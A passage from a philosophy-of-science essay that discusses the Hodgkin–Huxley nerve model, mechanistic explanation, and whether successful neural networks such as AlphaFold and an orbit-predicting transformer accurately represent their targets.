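*α*<sub>n</sub> = 0.01(10 − *V*) / (*e*<sup>(10 − *V*)/10</sup> − 1) and *β*<sub>n</sub> = 0.125*e*<sup>−*V*/80</sup>

per millisecond. At rest, these give *n* = 0.32 and *n*⁴ = 0.01. If the voltage stays 100 mV higher, *n*⁴ settles at about 0.85. The formula for *α*<sub>n</sub> resembles one for a charged particle in an electric field, but the match was imperfect, and they chose it partly because it was simple. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay better, but they did not think that the improvement was worth the added complication. They could also have described the sodium conductance with one variable that obeys a more complex equation, and again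 they took the option that was easier to use.

### Predicting the speed of the impulse

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations only to records from axons held at fixed voltages, where no impulse can occur. They then used the equations, without further adjustment, to calculate what an axon would do when its voltage could change freely.

An impulse travels because current flows along the inside of the axon and excites the next stretch. For an axon of radius *a* whose contents have electrical resistivity *R*, this current supplies the membrane with

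*I* = (*a*/2*R*) ∂²*V*/∂*x*²

where *x* is the distance along the axon. If the impulse keeps its shape while it moves at speed *θ*, then ∂²*V*/∂*x*² equals (1/*θ*²) ∂²*V*/∂*t*², so only derivatives with respect to time are left. Hodgkin and Huxley did not know *θ*, so they guessed a value and worked through the equations in small steps. With a wrong guess, the calculated voltage ran off toward plus or minus infinity. They adjusted the guess until the voltage returned to rest.

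For one axon at 18.5°C, the calculated impulse speed was 18.8 meters per second, about 11 percent below the measured speed of 21.2.

People had measured the speeds of nerve impulses long before, so the prediction was not novel on the temporal account. But it was novel in Zahar's sense, because Hodgkin and Huxley had not used the speed to build the model. They also pointed out that tuning the equations to get the right results would have been extremely difficult, because in most cases nobody could tell in advance how changing an equation would affect the solution.

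Besides the speed, the equations gave, among other things, roughly the right threshold for an impulse and the right length for the period afterward when the axon cannot fire again. They also reproduced the way an axon fires when the experimenter switches off a current that was holding its voltage below rest. While the voltage is low, *h* rises and *n* falls, so when the current stops, more sodium than usual can enter and less potassium can leave.

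The model also made some incorrect predictions. The calculated impulse peaked too sharply, and too many potassium ions crossed back and forth during it. Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for the potassium error.

Near the end of the paper, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that other equations could probably have done as well, and that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had imagined. But they did consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability, driven by voltage, were "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena. Selective realists draw much the same distinction. Hodgkin and Huxley drew it without knowing what would replace their proposed mechanism, which partly answers Stanford's objection about hindsight.

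### What biologists found in the membrane

In the 1960s, Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille argued that ions cross the membrane through protein pores, called ion channels, with gates that open and close. Many of their colleagues thought this premature. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver quotes Hille's recollection that prominent scientists at annual meetings would ask anyone who said "channel" to first declare that the word had no mechanistic implications.

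In the late 1970s it became possible to record the current through a single channel. Levy's *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* describes recordings that Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher published in 1980 from sodium channels in rat muscle cells. Each channel was either open or closed and switched at random. But when Sigworth and Neher added up several hundred recordings, they got a smooth current that rose and fell much like the current through a whole cell. Other researchers purified the channel proteins, sequenced them, altered them and blocked them with toxins. In 1998 Roderick MacKinnon's group published the structure of a potassium channel.

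The channels match the imagined particles in some ways. A potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens, which fits *n*⁴ well. The sodium channel has a separate part that blocks it, which fits *h*. In 1973, Armstrong and two colleagues used enzymes inside the axon to remove the blocking without stopping the channel from opening. But Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined particles moving across the membrane to open a channel, and no particles do this. The blocking itself also does not depend on voltage, although in the equations the rates for *h* depend on it directly.

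Craver calls the match between the equations and the channels "merely fortuitous". That seems right about the number four, since Hodgkin and Huxley would have accepted a higher power if it had been less trouble. But they correctly inferred from the delay that several things had to move before the path could open, so that part of the match wasn't luck.

Hodgkin and Huxley had a stronger argument for another claim, that whatever controls the membrane's sodium conductance must behave as if it carried about six charges. They calculated this number from the finding that a change of only 4 mV could multiply the conductance by *e*, or about 2.7. A single charge responds far less sharply to an electric field, because random thermal motion largely hides the effect of so small a voltage. They realized that moving these charges should itself produce a small current, but they could not detect one. Physiologists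 detected it in the 1970s, independently confirming what Hodgkin and Huxley had inferred from measurements about something unobservable, much as Galle's observation confirmed the existence of Neptune.

### Describing a mechanism or only its behavior

Craver argues that the equations, by themselves, did not explain the action potential. He calls them a phenomenological model because they do not describe the mechanism, as an explanatory model must. Similarly, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers without showing how people multiply. He compares the equations for *n*, *m* and *h* to Ptolemy's epicycles because they reproduce the changes in conductance without describing what physically changes.

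Some models fall between these extremes. A mechanism sketch describes some parts but leaves gaps, sometimes hidden by words such as "activate" or "encode" that name a process without describing it. A how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, whether or not they exist, while a how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. Craver regards the four particles as a how-possibly model. He regards what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about ions and membranes as a sketch that gave a partial explanation.

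He cares about the difference because someone who knows the mechanism can answer more questions about what would happen if conditions changed. For example, tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, stops nerve impulses. Modelers can represent this by setting the sodium conductance to zero, but they need to know about the channels to say why the poison has this effect, or what other molecule might have it.

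Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this idea into a test that philosophers call the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement. A model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism that produces it, and the mathematical relations among the variables correspond to causal relations among those things. (Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have since proposed a looser version for neural networks.)

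One model they discuss, the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model, describes people wagging their index fingers in alternation. As people speed up, their fingers suddenly start to move together. The model predicts this switch with an equation for the timing of one finger relative to the other. But nothing in the equation corresponds to a part of the nervous system, so the model fails the test.

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations partly meet the requirement that a model's terms correspond to things in the world. In 1952, physiologists could measure and control the things that *V*, *C* and the ionic currents represented, but no one had identified anything that the gating variables represented. Biologists later found that *n* roughly tracks the state of a channel subunit, and the equations did not change. So a model can meet the requirement before anyone can know that it does, and its success at prediction doesn't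 settle whether it does.

### Did the equations explain the impulse in 1952?

The model seems to be an ideal example for Hempel's theory of explanation, because the impulse follows from facts about the axon and physical laws such as Ohm's law. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* (2008), Craver replies that deriving a phenomenon from laws is not enough to explain it. Equations do not show which of their variables are causes, as the air mattress example illustrated with the ideal gas law.

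Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, answers that the equations get their causal content from their context. Hodgkin and Huxley set the voltage and watched the conductance change, and they wrote that the entry of sodium "causes the rising phase". Pence relies on James Woodward's account of causation, in which a causal claim describes how one thing would change if someone intervened on another. The equations implied, for example, that someone could in principle remove the blocking of sodium without removing the opening, as Armstrong later did. They were wrong about how voltage affects the blocking, and Pence points out that a summary of data could not be wrong in that way.

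On this reading, the disclaimer was about underdetermination. Hodgkin and Huxley could not tell whether one complex variable or two simple ones governed the sodium conductance, so they declined to say that their success favored either. This explains why they could, in the same paper, reject their earlier idea that sodium crossed the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier molecule. If that were right, raising the voltage should first have produced a large outward current, but they found none.

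Pence makes a good case that the equations were causal claims and explained how the impulse depends on voltage and ions. But they still did not explain why the conductance depends on voltage, which is the gap Craver describes. Pence holds that the model explained the action potential as Hodgkin and Huxley conceived of it, but accepts that it may not do so if the question is framed differently.

Levy goes further and argues that leaving out the structure of the channels made the explanation better. To explain how many tiny events add up to a smooth impulse, we need to know only that the membrane contains many independent gates, each open or closed, with probabilities that depend on voltage. If each of *N* gates is open with probability *p*, the fraction open will typically differ from *p* by about

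√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

With *p* = 0.5, the standard deviation of the fraction of open gates is 0.05 for a hundred gates and 0.0005 for a million. A large membrane therefore behaves predictably even though each gate opens at random. The shape of the protein makes no difference to this result, so describing it would only distract from the explanation. Single-channel recordings, which researchers could make without knowing the channels' structure, confirmed that the gates open at random.

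Levy admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never stated this picture explicitly. They had some evidence for it. For example, warming the axon made the sodium conductance rise much faster but hardly changed its maximum, as one would expect if heat speeds up gates without adding new ones. Still, Levy may be crediting the 1952 paper with an explanation that became clear only later.

Another reason to leave out detail is to explain why different neurons behave alike. Many neurons with different sets of channels begin to fire very slowly when the input just passes threshold, then speed up smoothly as it grows. Mathematicians have shown that models of such neurons all reduce to the same simple equation near the threshold. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that a model of this kind can explain without meeting Kaplan and Craver's requirement. A detailed description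 of one neuron's channels would not show why neurons with other channels behave the same way.

These arguments show that the right amount of detail depends on the question, not that accuracy about the mechanism is unimportant. Levy's explanation would fail if the gates did not exist or if they all opened together.

### Idealization

Idealization, as philosophers use the term, means assuming something false, which is different from leaving something out. The Hodgkin–Huxley model does both. It leaves out the structure of the channels, and it assumes that the membrane is a perfect capacitor, that conductance changes smoothly, and that ion concentrations stay fixed. In fact, an isolated axon slowly loses its concentration gradients as sodium leaks in and potassium leaks out.

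Idealized models are a problem for realists because they can predict well even though scientists know that some of their assumptions are false. One reply is that scientists can often work out where a false assumption will cause errors and how large they will be. When they can, its falsehood is much less of a threat to realism. Hodgkin and Huxley traced the overly sharp peak to their potassium conductance, which rose too early. They thought that assuming a perfect capacitor probably explained why the calculated voltage fell too little just after an electric shock. The assumption of smooth conductance is harmless in a giant axon, by the square-root formula above, but it can fail in very thin axons, where a few channels opening by chance can affect whether the cell fires.

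### Incompatible models of one neuron

Scientists also use models of the same neuron that contradict one another. The integrate-and-fire model, common in simulations of large networks, leaves out sodium and potassium. The voltage builds up with the input, and when it reaches a fixed threshold, the program records an impulse and resets the voltage. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the threshold depends on the recent voltage. If the input grows slowly enough, *h* falls and *n* rises as it grows, and the axon never fires. But the basic integrate-and-fire model fires whenever the voltage reaches the threshold, however slowly it rises.

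The philosopher Michela Massimi thinks that realists can accept such conflicts. Her perspectival realism holds that scientists gain knowledge of a world independent of them, but always from a perspective shaped by their time, culture and available methods. In *Perspectival Realism* (2022), she argues that models help people work out what is possible, and need not each be a partial picture of their target. She adds that scientists with different perspectives can together learn more than any one group alone.

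This fits much of what neuroscientists do. People who use integrate-and-fire models generally want to know what a large network could do rather than how a squid axon will respond to a slowly rising current. They know that the assumption of a fixed threshold is false and do not assert it.

Anjan Chakravartty raised an objection to earlier versions of perspectivism that also applies here. If there is a fact about which of two conflicting neuron models is right in a given situation, ordinary realism is enough, since each model gets some facts right and others wrong. If the facts depend on the perspective, the view no longer seems to be realism about the neuron. Massimi can coherently answer that our ways of knowing depend on perspective but the facts do not, though few realists would deny that.

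The objection is stronger when scientists believe both of the competing models. As *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* points out, the Hodgkin–Huxley model treats the impulse as purely electrical, but nerves also swell slightly, and warm and cool, as an impulse passes. In 2005, Thomas Heimburg and Andrew Jackson proposed that the impulse is a kind of sound wave in the membrane. Their theory is a minority view, but *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* argues that incompatible approaches to the nerve signal can jointly advance understanding of it.

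Having two perspectives on the nerve impulse may well prompt new experiments. When two impulses meet head-on, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations imply that both stop, because each runs into a stretch of membrane that has just fired and cannot yet fire again. Heimburg and Jackson's theory implies that they pass through each other. Physiologists had long reported that the impulses stop, but in 2014 Heimburg and colleagues reported that they pass through each other in earthworm nerves. Other researchers dispute this result. Having both perspectives made the experiment worth doing, but the theories cannot both be right about what happens in the same nerve.

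## AlphaFold and a no-miracles argument for trained networks

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Hodgkin and Huxley chose every term in their equations and could say which ones readers should not take literally. AlphaFold 2's weights came from training, and nobody can say what most of them correspond to, if anything. Some philosophers nevertheless argue that the network's success is evidence that it represents proteins accurately, much as a theory's success is supposed to be evidence that the theory is true.

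### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in about twenty kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can find the shape by experiment, for instance by scattering X-rays from a crystal of the protein, but this can take months or years. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly on these structures.

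If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can make a matching mutation in the other advantageous, so the two tend to change together across related proteins. AlphaFold 2 uses this evidence of contact by working from an alignment of many related sequences. Its first stage, the Evoformer, processes the alignment, along with known structures of similar proteins, and produces a table with information about how each pair of amino acids is likely to be arranged. The second stage, the structure module, turns the table into positions for the atoms and refines them over several rounds.

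The designers also built in some geometry. The distances between any three amino acids A, B and C must satisfy the triangle inequality, *d*(A,C) ≤ *d*(A,B) + *d*(B,C), so the Evoformer updates its information about each pair using the other two sides of the triangles that include that pair. But the designers left much of the chemistry to training. Jumper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that the network gets hydrogen bonds right without a formula for scoring them.

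In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a round of a regular contest that compares predicted protein structures with unpublished experimental ones. AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8. John Moult, a co-founder of the contest, said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. Randolph (2026), in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, adds that this was true of the contest's task but not of structural biology as a whole. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still have trouble predicting those shapes.

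Philosophers have mostly discussed AlphaFold 2, which is no longer the leading system. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, drugs and other molecules. In February 2026 DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, announced a more accurate successor, IsoDDE. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that in May the research institute Biohub released 1.1 billion predicted structures and a model, ESMFold2, which it says outperforms AlphaFold 3. DeepMind has since dissolved the AlphaFold team.

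Proteins are too small to see, so the structures that AlphaFold 2 predicts are unobservable in van Fraassen's sense. A constructive empiricist would treat them as guides to what X-ray experiments will show. But the argument about trained networks is mainly about whether the activity inside the network corresponds to anything in the protein.

### Extending the argument to networks

In 2024 the philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel adapted the no-miracles argument to AI systems that scientists use for prediction. They started from Dawid and Hartmann's version, which relies on a field's record of success. Their argument runs as follows, taking the field's success rate as given:

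1. A system that accurately represents what its task is about will probably predict successfully.
2. A system that does not will probably fail.
3. So a system that predicts successfully probably represents its subject accurately.

They claim only that the argument is as good as the traditional one, not that it is sound. Anyone who finds the conclusion about networks absurd could therefore treat that absurdity as a reason to reject the traditional argument too.

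The traditional argument is about truth, but a network contains no sentences that could be true or false, so Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel replace truth with accuracy. A map is not a sentence either, but it can show the course of the Nile more or less accurately. Philosophers already talk about scientific models this way. A pendulum with friction and a regular push is a more accurate model of a grandfather clock than a simple pendulum is, though neither model is true or false.

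A harder problem is that many accounts of scientific representation require a user whose intentions make the model a representation. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel answer that a representation has to be *about* its target, but that nobody has to intend this. Most psychologists think that patterns of brain activity represent things, although nobody inside the brain interprets them. Philosophers have tried to explain this by what causes the patterns, what structure they share with the world, or what function they have. Any of these explanations could also apply to a network. The Evoformer, for example, has the function of working out which parts of the protein are close together, and AlphaFold 2 would probably predict the wrong structure if the Evoformer did this badly.

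This reply is about internal representations. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also warns against confusing these with scientific representations. Even if the argument succeeds, biologists may be unable to reason with the parts of AlphaFold 2 as physiologists reason with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel accept that their argument does not show how the network represents proteins.

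The no-miracles argument is hard to apply to AlphaFold 2 because no one can point to a theory inside it. One reply is that scientists never predict anything from a theory alone. Le Verrier needed much more than Newton's law to find Neptune. On this view, success supports the accuracy of the whole apparatus rather than any single law. That makes the argument easier to apply to networks, but it also weakens the conclusion. Le Verrier also relied on the Titius–Bode rule, which failed for Neptune, so an apparatus can succeed even when some of its parts are badly wrong.

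They argue that AlphaFold 2's success must depend on what the network is like now, so it isn't enough to say that engineers adjusted it until it predicted well. An identical network that came into existence by accident would predict just as well. Leplin made the same point about Wimbledon finalists.

The reply is correct, but it does not protect the second premise, because training selects networks for success whether or not they represent anything accurately. Suppose 80 percent of the networks in a field succeed, and those that represent their subject accurately succeed with probability 0.9. If inaccurate networks succeed with probability 0.1, Dawid and Hartmann's formula implies that a successful network is accurate with probability 0.98. If training raises the success rate of inaccurate networks to 0.7 and 80 percent of all networks still succeed, that probability drops to about 0.56.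 The argument therefore depends on how likely a network is to succeed without representing its subject accurately, which researchers can test.

### Quasi-representations

In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) retreat to the weaker conclusion that success supports the existence of hidden "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something. Unlike the earlier argument, this one does not need a theory of how a machine's state can be about a protein. Such theories are controversial. Florian Boge, for example, has argued that talk of representations inside a network is at best a metaphor unless a human interprets them.

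Their main example is GraphCast, a network that forecasts global weather. Suppose some pattern of activity in the network varied with the strength of a storm, and the forecast depended on this pattern. We could then say that the pattern corresponds to the storm and helps predict it, without deciding whether the pattern is about the storm.

The realist conclusion is now only that a successful network contains something that matches its target well enough to explain its success. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel say that both selective realists and anti-realists can accept this. A constructive empiricist could agree that GraphCast has captured reliable patterns in the weather and still believe nothing about unobservable things. The traditional argument was supposed to rule out that position, so the new version is more plausible partly because it drops the claim that realists and anti-realists disagree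 about.

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel also defend their view against the charge that it is trivial because even a list of known proteins and their shapes matches something in the world. Their defense is stronger because they do not count correct answers about the training data as success, and a list would fail on any protein that wasn't on it.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that networks often understand their targets, in the sense that they contain internal models that track real regularities and support reliable predictions. But he thinks they usually fall short of scientific understanding, partly because their internal terms do not correspond to the target and they do little to unify different phenomena.

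### Are a network's outputs predictions?

Engineers call every output of a network a prediction, even its answer to an example it was trained on. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, argue that most successful outputs are closer to what philosophers call accommodation. On their definitions, adapted from Roger White, a trained network's correct output for an input is an accommodation if training selected the network to give that output for that input, and a prediction if it did not.

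Every correct answer about an unseen input seems to count as a prediction under these definitions. Pizzochero and Ratti disagree, because they think training selects a network for the patterns in its data, not for its individual answers. They borrow the idea of a "real pattern" from Daniel Dennett. A picture made of dots contains a real pattern if one can describe the picture more briefly than by listing every dot, for example as five black bars.

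To illustrate this, Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to recognize breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They used small tissue images from one Dutch hospital, each labeled by pathologists. They then tested the network on slides held back from the same hospital and on 34,904 images from another hospital that prepared and stained its slides differently. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen cancerous image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

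New images from the first hospital ideally contain the same patterns as the training images, both of cancer and of the hospital's stains, so Pizzochero and Ratti count correct answers about them as pure accommodations. Images from the second hospital share the cancer patterns but not the stain patterns, so correct answers about them are partly accommodation and partly prediction. A pure prediction would be about an image that shared no patterns with the training data, and the network could get it right only by luck.

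They also propose a score for how far an output is from pure accommodation. Near its end, the network turns each image *x* into a list of 512 numbers, *z*(*x*), which they scale to length 1. The prediction score is the average distance from *z*(*x*) to the lists for the *k* most similar training images, divided by √2:

*S* = (1/(*k*√2)) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> ‖*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>)‖

None of the numbers is negative, so two lists can be at most √2 apart, and *S* lies between 0 (accommodation) and 1 (prediction). With *k* = 10, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. The network was also less confident about images with higher scores, even when it was right.

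To show that this is not limited to a small network, they tested ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million weights. In this test it fills in missing amino acids, much as a language model fills in missing words, rather than predicting structures. They took 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, about five years after ESM-2's training data ends, and hid 15 percent of each sequence. For the 5,583 amino acids that the model got right, the median score was 0.17, again with *k* = 10. They compared the proteins with a sample of 10,000 training sequences, and using the full training set could only have lowered the scores. But as they note, most new entries in such databases are relatives of old ones, so a typical new protein is not a very demanding test.

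Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the no-miracles argument for networks faces a dilemma. If success requires strictly novel predictions, networks almost never succeed. If it requires only correct answers about somewhat unfamiliar inputs, most of their successes are accommodations, and training explains them without a miracle.

However, the prediction score measures distance in the network's own representation. If the network had learned to ignore stains, it would represent cancerous tissue from both hospitals similarly, and its scores would be low because it had learned what the images have in common. The scores were nearly the same at both hospitals, although the slides look different. A realist could take this as a sign that the network had captured something about cancer.

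Selection at the first hospital also does not fully explain success at the second, because a network that relied on the first hospital's stains could have passed the same training and then failed elsewhere. Pizzochero and Ratti accept that success at a new hospital is evidence that the network has found features common to both, which they take to be features of the disease. Realists therefore still have much of the evidence they wanted, even if Pizzochero and Ratti refuse to call it prediction.

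Their criterion also seems to count the discovery of Neptune as an accommodation, since Neptune obeys the same law that astronomers had accepted because it fitted the other planets. Pizzochero and Ratti discuss a similar worry about general relativity. They answer that Einstein also relied on principles that did not come from the data, whereas the constraints on a network are usually generic. But AlphaFold 2's designers built knowledge about proteins into it, so it does not fit this contrast neatly.

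### Theory in the network's design

Boge doubts that scientists can use networks as representations, because that would require the parts of a network to have meanings they lack. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, one can ask what *n* stands for, but a single unit in a network often responds to an odd mixture of features, and many weights may stand for nothing. Kieval adds that the main problem is how the weights depend on each other, not how many there are. In a deep network, the effect of changing one weight depends on many others. A linear statistical model can have thousands of terms and still be easy to interpret, because each term gives the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same.

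Sullivan replies to such doubts by comparing networks to toy models. She adds that people who build networks also idealize when they choose the data and the design. Kieval agrees about the idealization but thinks the comparison leaves out how scientists use toy models. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, one variable stands for predators and another for prey, so an ecologist can ask what would happen if the predators died faster. Researchers who apply a general-purpose network usually have no such variables to reason with.

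For the same reason, Kieval argues that such networks fail one of Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's conditions for justified inferences, namely that researchers interpret the networks' elements in light of what they know about the target.

AlphaFold 2 is Kieval's example of a network whose design partly makes up for this. Its designers used their knowledge of proteins and geometry to limit what it could learn, which Kieval calls "indirect characterization".

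AlphaFold 3 makes this suggestion harder to assess. Its designers removed some of the special treatment of amino acids and relied less on evolutionary data, which allowed them to train it on many more kinds of molecules. It still placed drug-like molecules more accurately than earlier programs, so less theory did not mean worse predictions. But Kieval's claim is about when we can justifiably trust that a network represents its target, not about which network is most accurate. On this view, we have less reason to assume that AlphaFold 3 has learned the relevant chemistry, so direct tests of what it has learned matter more.

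### Has AlphaFold learned physics?

A protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy. In principle, one could predict the shape from physics alone by calculating the energy of every possible shape and choosing the one with the lowest, but there are far too many shapes to try. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, suggested that AlphaFold has learned something like an energy function and uses evolutionary data to narrow the search for the minimum.

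They tested this with 133 proteins and thousands of candidate structures for each, most of them wrong. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and one candidate at a time, without any related sequences, and ranked the candidates by the network's confidence and how far it changed them. The average rank correlation with the candidates' real quality was 0.925, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.760 for a well-known energy function designed by hand. Yet AlphaFold predicted the structures badly when it had neither a candidate nor related sequences. One would expect this if it could recognize a good structure but not find one unaided.

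Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for any score that is best near the true structure. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) also reports evidence for a learned energy function, but concludes that it probably resembles the real one only near the energy minima. If so, AlphaFold could be right about which shapes are stable but wrong about how a protein folds into them.

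Other evidence suggests that AlphaFold relies on what is typical of the Protein Data Bank. Jumper and colleagues report that it can predict the shape of a protein that folds only around a heme group (the iron-containing part of hemoglobin), even when the input omits the heme. A physical simulation of the chain alone should not produce that shape. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024) attributes some of AlphaFold's successes with proteins that can fold in two ways to memorized structures.

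AlphaFold's structures nevertheless do more than match the archive. Chemists have used them to search for new molecules that bind to proteins. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) says that such searches found about as many molecules, of about the same quality, as searches based on experimental structures. A selective realist could reasonably believe that AlphaFold 2 represents many stable shapes accurately without believing that it represents the forces that produce them.

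### Binding sites that no longer bind

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict the position of a ligand, a small molecule that attaches to a protein. On a standard benchmark, with the binding site given, AlphaFold 3 placed over 93 percent of ligands within 2 ångströms of the right position, while a traditional physics-based program placed about 60 percent that accurately. By the no-miracles argument, AlphaFold 3 should have learned a good deal about why molecules bind.

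Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by altering binding sites. They began with a protein called CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven amino acids hold the ATP in place. They replaced all eleven with glycine, the smallest amino acid, then with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket, and finally with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible. They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, and ran physical simulations for comparison:

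| Amino acids in the binding site | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Where the four programs put the ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | In the pocket |
| Glycine | 0.42 | In the pocket |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 | Entirely in the pocket (two programs), or displaced but still near it |
| Dissimilar | 0.00 | In the pocket |

The programs weren't clearly wrong about the glycine version, because ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocks it. The other two versions should not bind ATP. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but three of the four programs did much the same with a protein and ligand that were not. When Masters and colleagues altered 285 complexes in these ways and ran AlphaFold 3 on them, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

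The programs did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with three positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel, AlphaFold 3 and one other program moved the molecule partly out of the pocket. The other two programs hardly moved it.

Masters and colleagues' explanation is that changing a few amino acids barely affects which related proteins the search finds, so much of the network's input stays the same, and those related proteins do bind ATP in that pocket. The experiment therefore changed the cause of binding but left most of what normally accompanies it in place.

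*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem without altering any proteins. The study used 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the training cutoffs of AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs. The programs did well on complexes that resembled their training data and much worse on others. For familiar complexes, copying the ligand's position from the most similar training example and adjusting it slightly worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3. A physics-based program given the correct protein shape did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones do not seem physically harder.

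They also found that 87 percent of the complexes in the standard set closely resembled the training data. That makes AlphaFold 3's high score much less surprising and undermines the second premise of the argument for networks. A program can succeed on such a test by recognizing familiar cases, without accurately representing what makes a molecule bind.

Physical plausibility is not enough either. The program Boltz-1x uses formulas from physics to steer its predictions away from impossible structures. This removed most overlapping atoms and similar errors, but Boltz-1x still did worse on unfamiliar complexes.

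Škrinjar and colleagues contrast these results with AlphaFold 2's performance on proteins alone. They say it does generalize, including to difficult proteins unlike any in the archive, because it learned from the evolutionary record in billions of sequences. It does worse on proteins with no known relatives. Drug-like molecules have no comparable record, and most appear in only a few known structures.

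Later networks may overcome this limit. Isomorphic Labs reports that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the complexes in Škrinjar and colleagues' collection that least resemble the training data. Success on these complexes is better evidence of accurate representation than success on familiar ones, because copying a known complex would rarely give the right answer. Altering the binding sites would test this further, since a network that represents the causes of binding should move the ATP out of a pocket that can no longer hold it.

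## A neural network trained to predict planetary orbits

In 2025 a group at Harvard and MIT trained a neural network to predict planetary orbits and then tested whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity. Such a test is hard to run on AlphaFold because protein folding, unlike orbits, has no known short formula to compare the network with. The researchers also simulated the orbits, so they knew exactly which law the planets followed, and no later anomaly like Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds could show that law to be wrong.

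### Predicting the positions

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They recorded the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months, and rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

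On new solar systems, the network's *R*² was above 0.9999. *R*² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions capture, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Planets move little between observations, so a high score is easier to get than it sounds. Repeating the planet's last position would score about 0.998, measured against each orbit's average position. The network did far better, and even a hundred steps ahead its mean squared error was about a thousandth of what repeating the last position would give.

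To produce the orbits, Vafa and colleagues solved Kepler's equation,

*E* − *e* sin *E* = 2π*t*/*T*

where *t* is the time since the planet was closest to the star, *T* is the time it takes to go around, *e* is the eccentricity, and the angle *E* gives the planet's place on its ellipse. Newton's law implies this equation for a star and a single planet, but one can solve it without calculating any forces. The simulation left out the planets' small pulls on one another. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law therefore predict exactly the same positions in these data, and no degree of accuracy could show which of them the network had learned.

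### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how the network generalizes from a few examples of a new task. When a method learns from limited data, its predictions about new cases depend on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to treat certain cases as alike. In Newton's mechanics, what happens next depends only on the system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should treat similar states alike.

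Their test, the inductive bias probe, works like this:

1. Choose a random linear function of the state and calculate its value for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those examples, which means training it further so that it outputs these values instead of positions.
3. Do the same with 99 other functions, and run all 100 copies on the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how closely the copies' outputs for the two agree.
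5. Compare the results with those of a simple model that receives the true state.

If *m*<sub>D</sub> is the copy fine-tuned on data set *D*, the agreement for inputs *x*<sub>i</sub> and *x*<sub>j</sub> is

*I*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>) = −(1/100) Σ<sub>D</sub> [*m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>)]²

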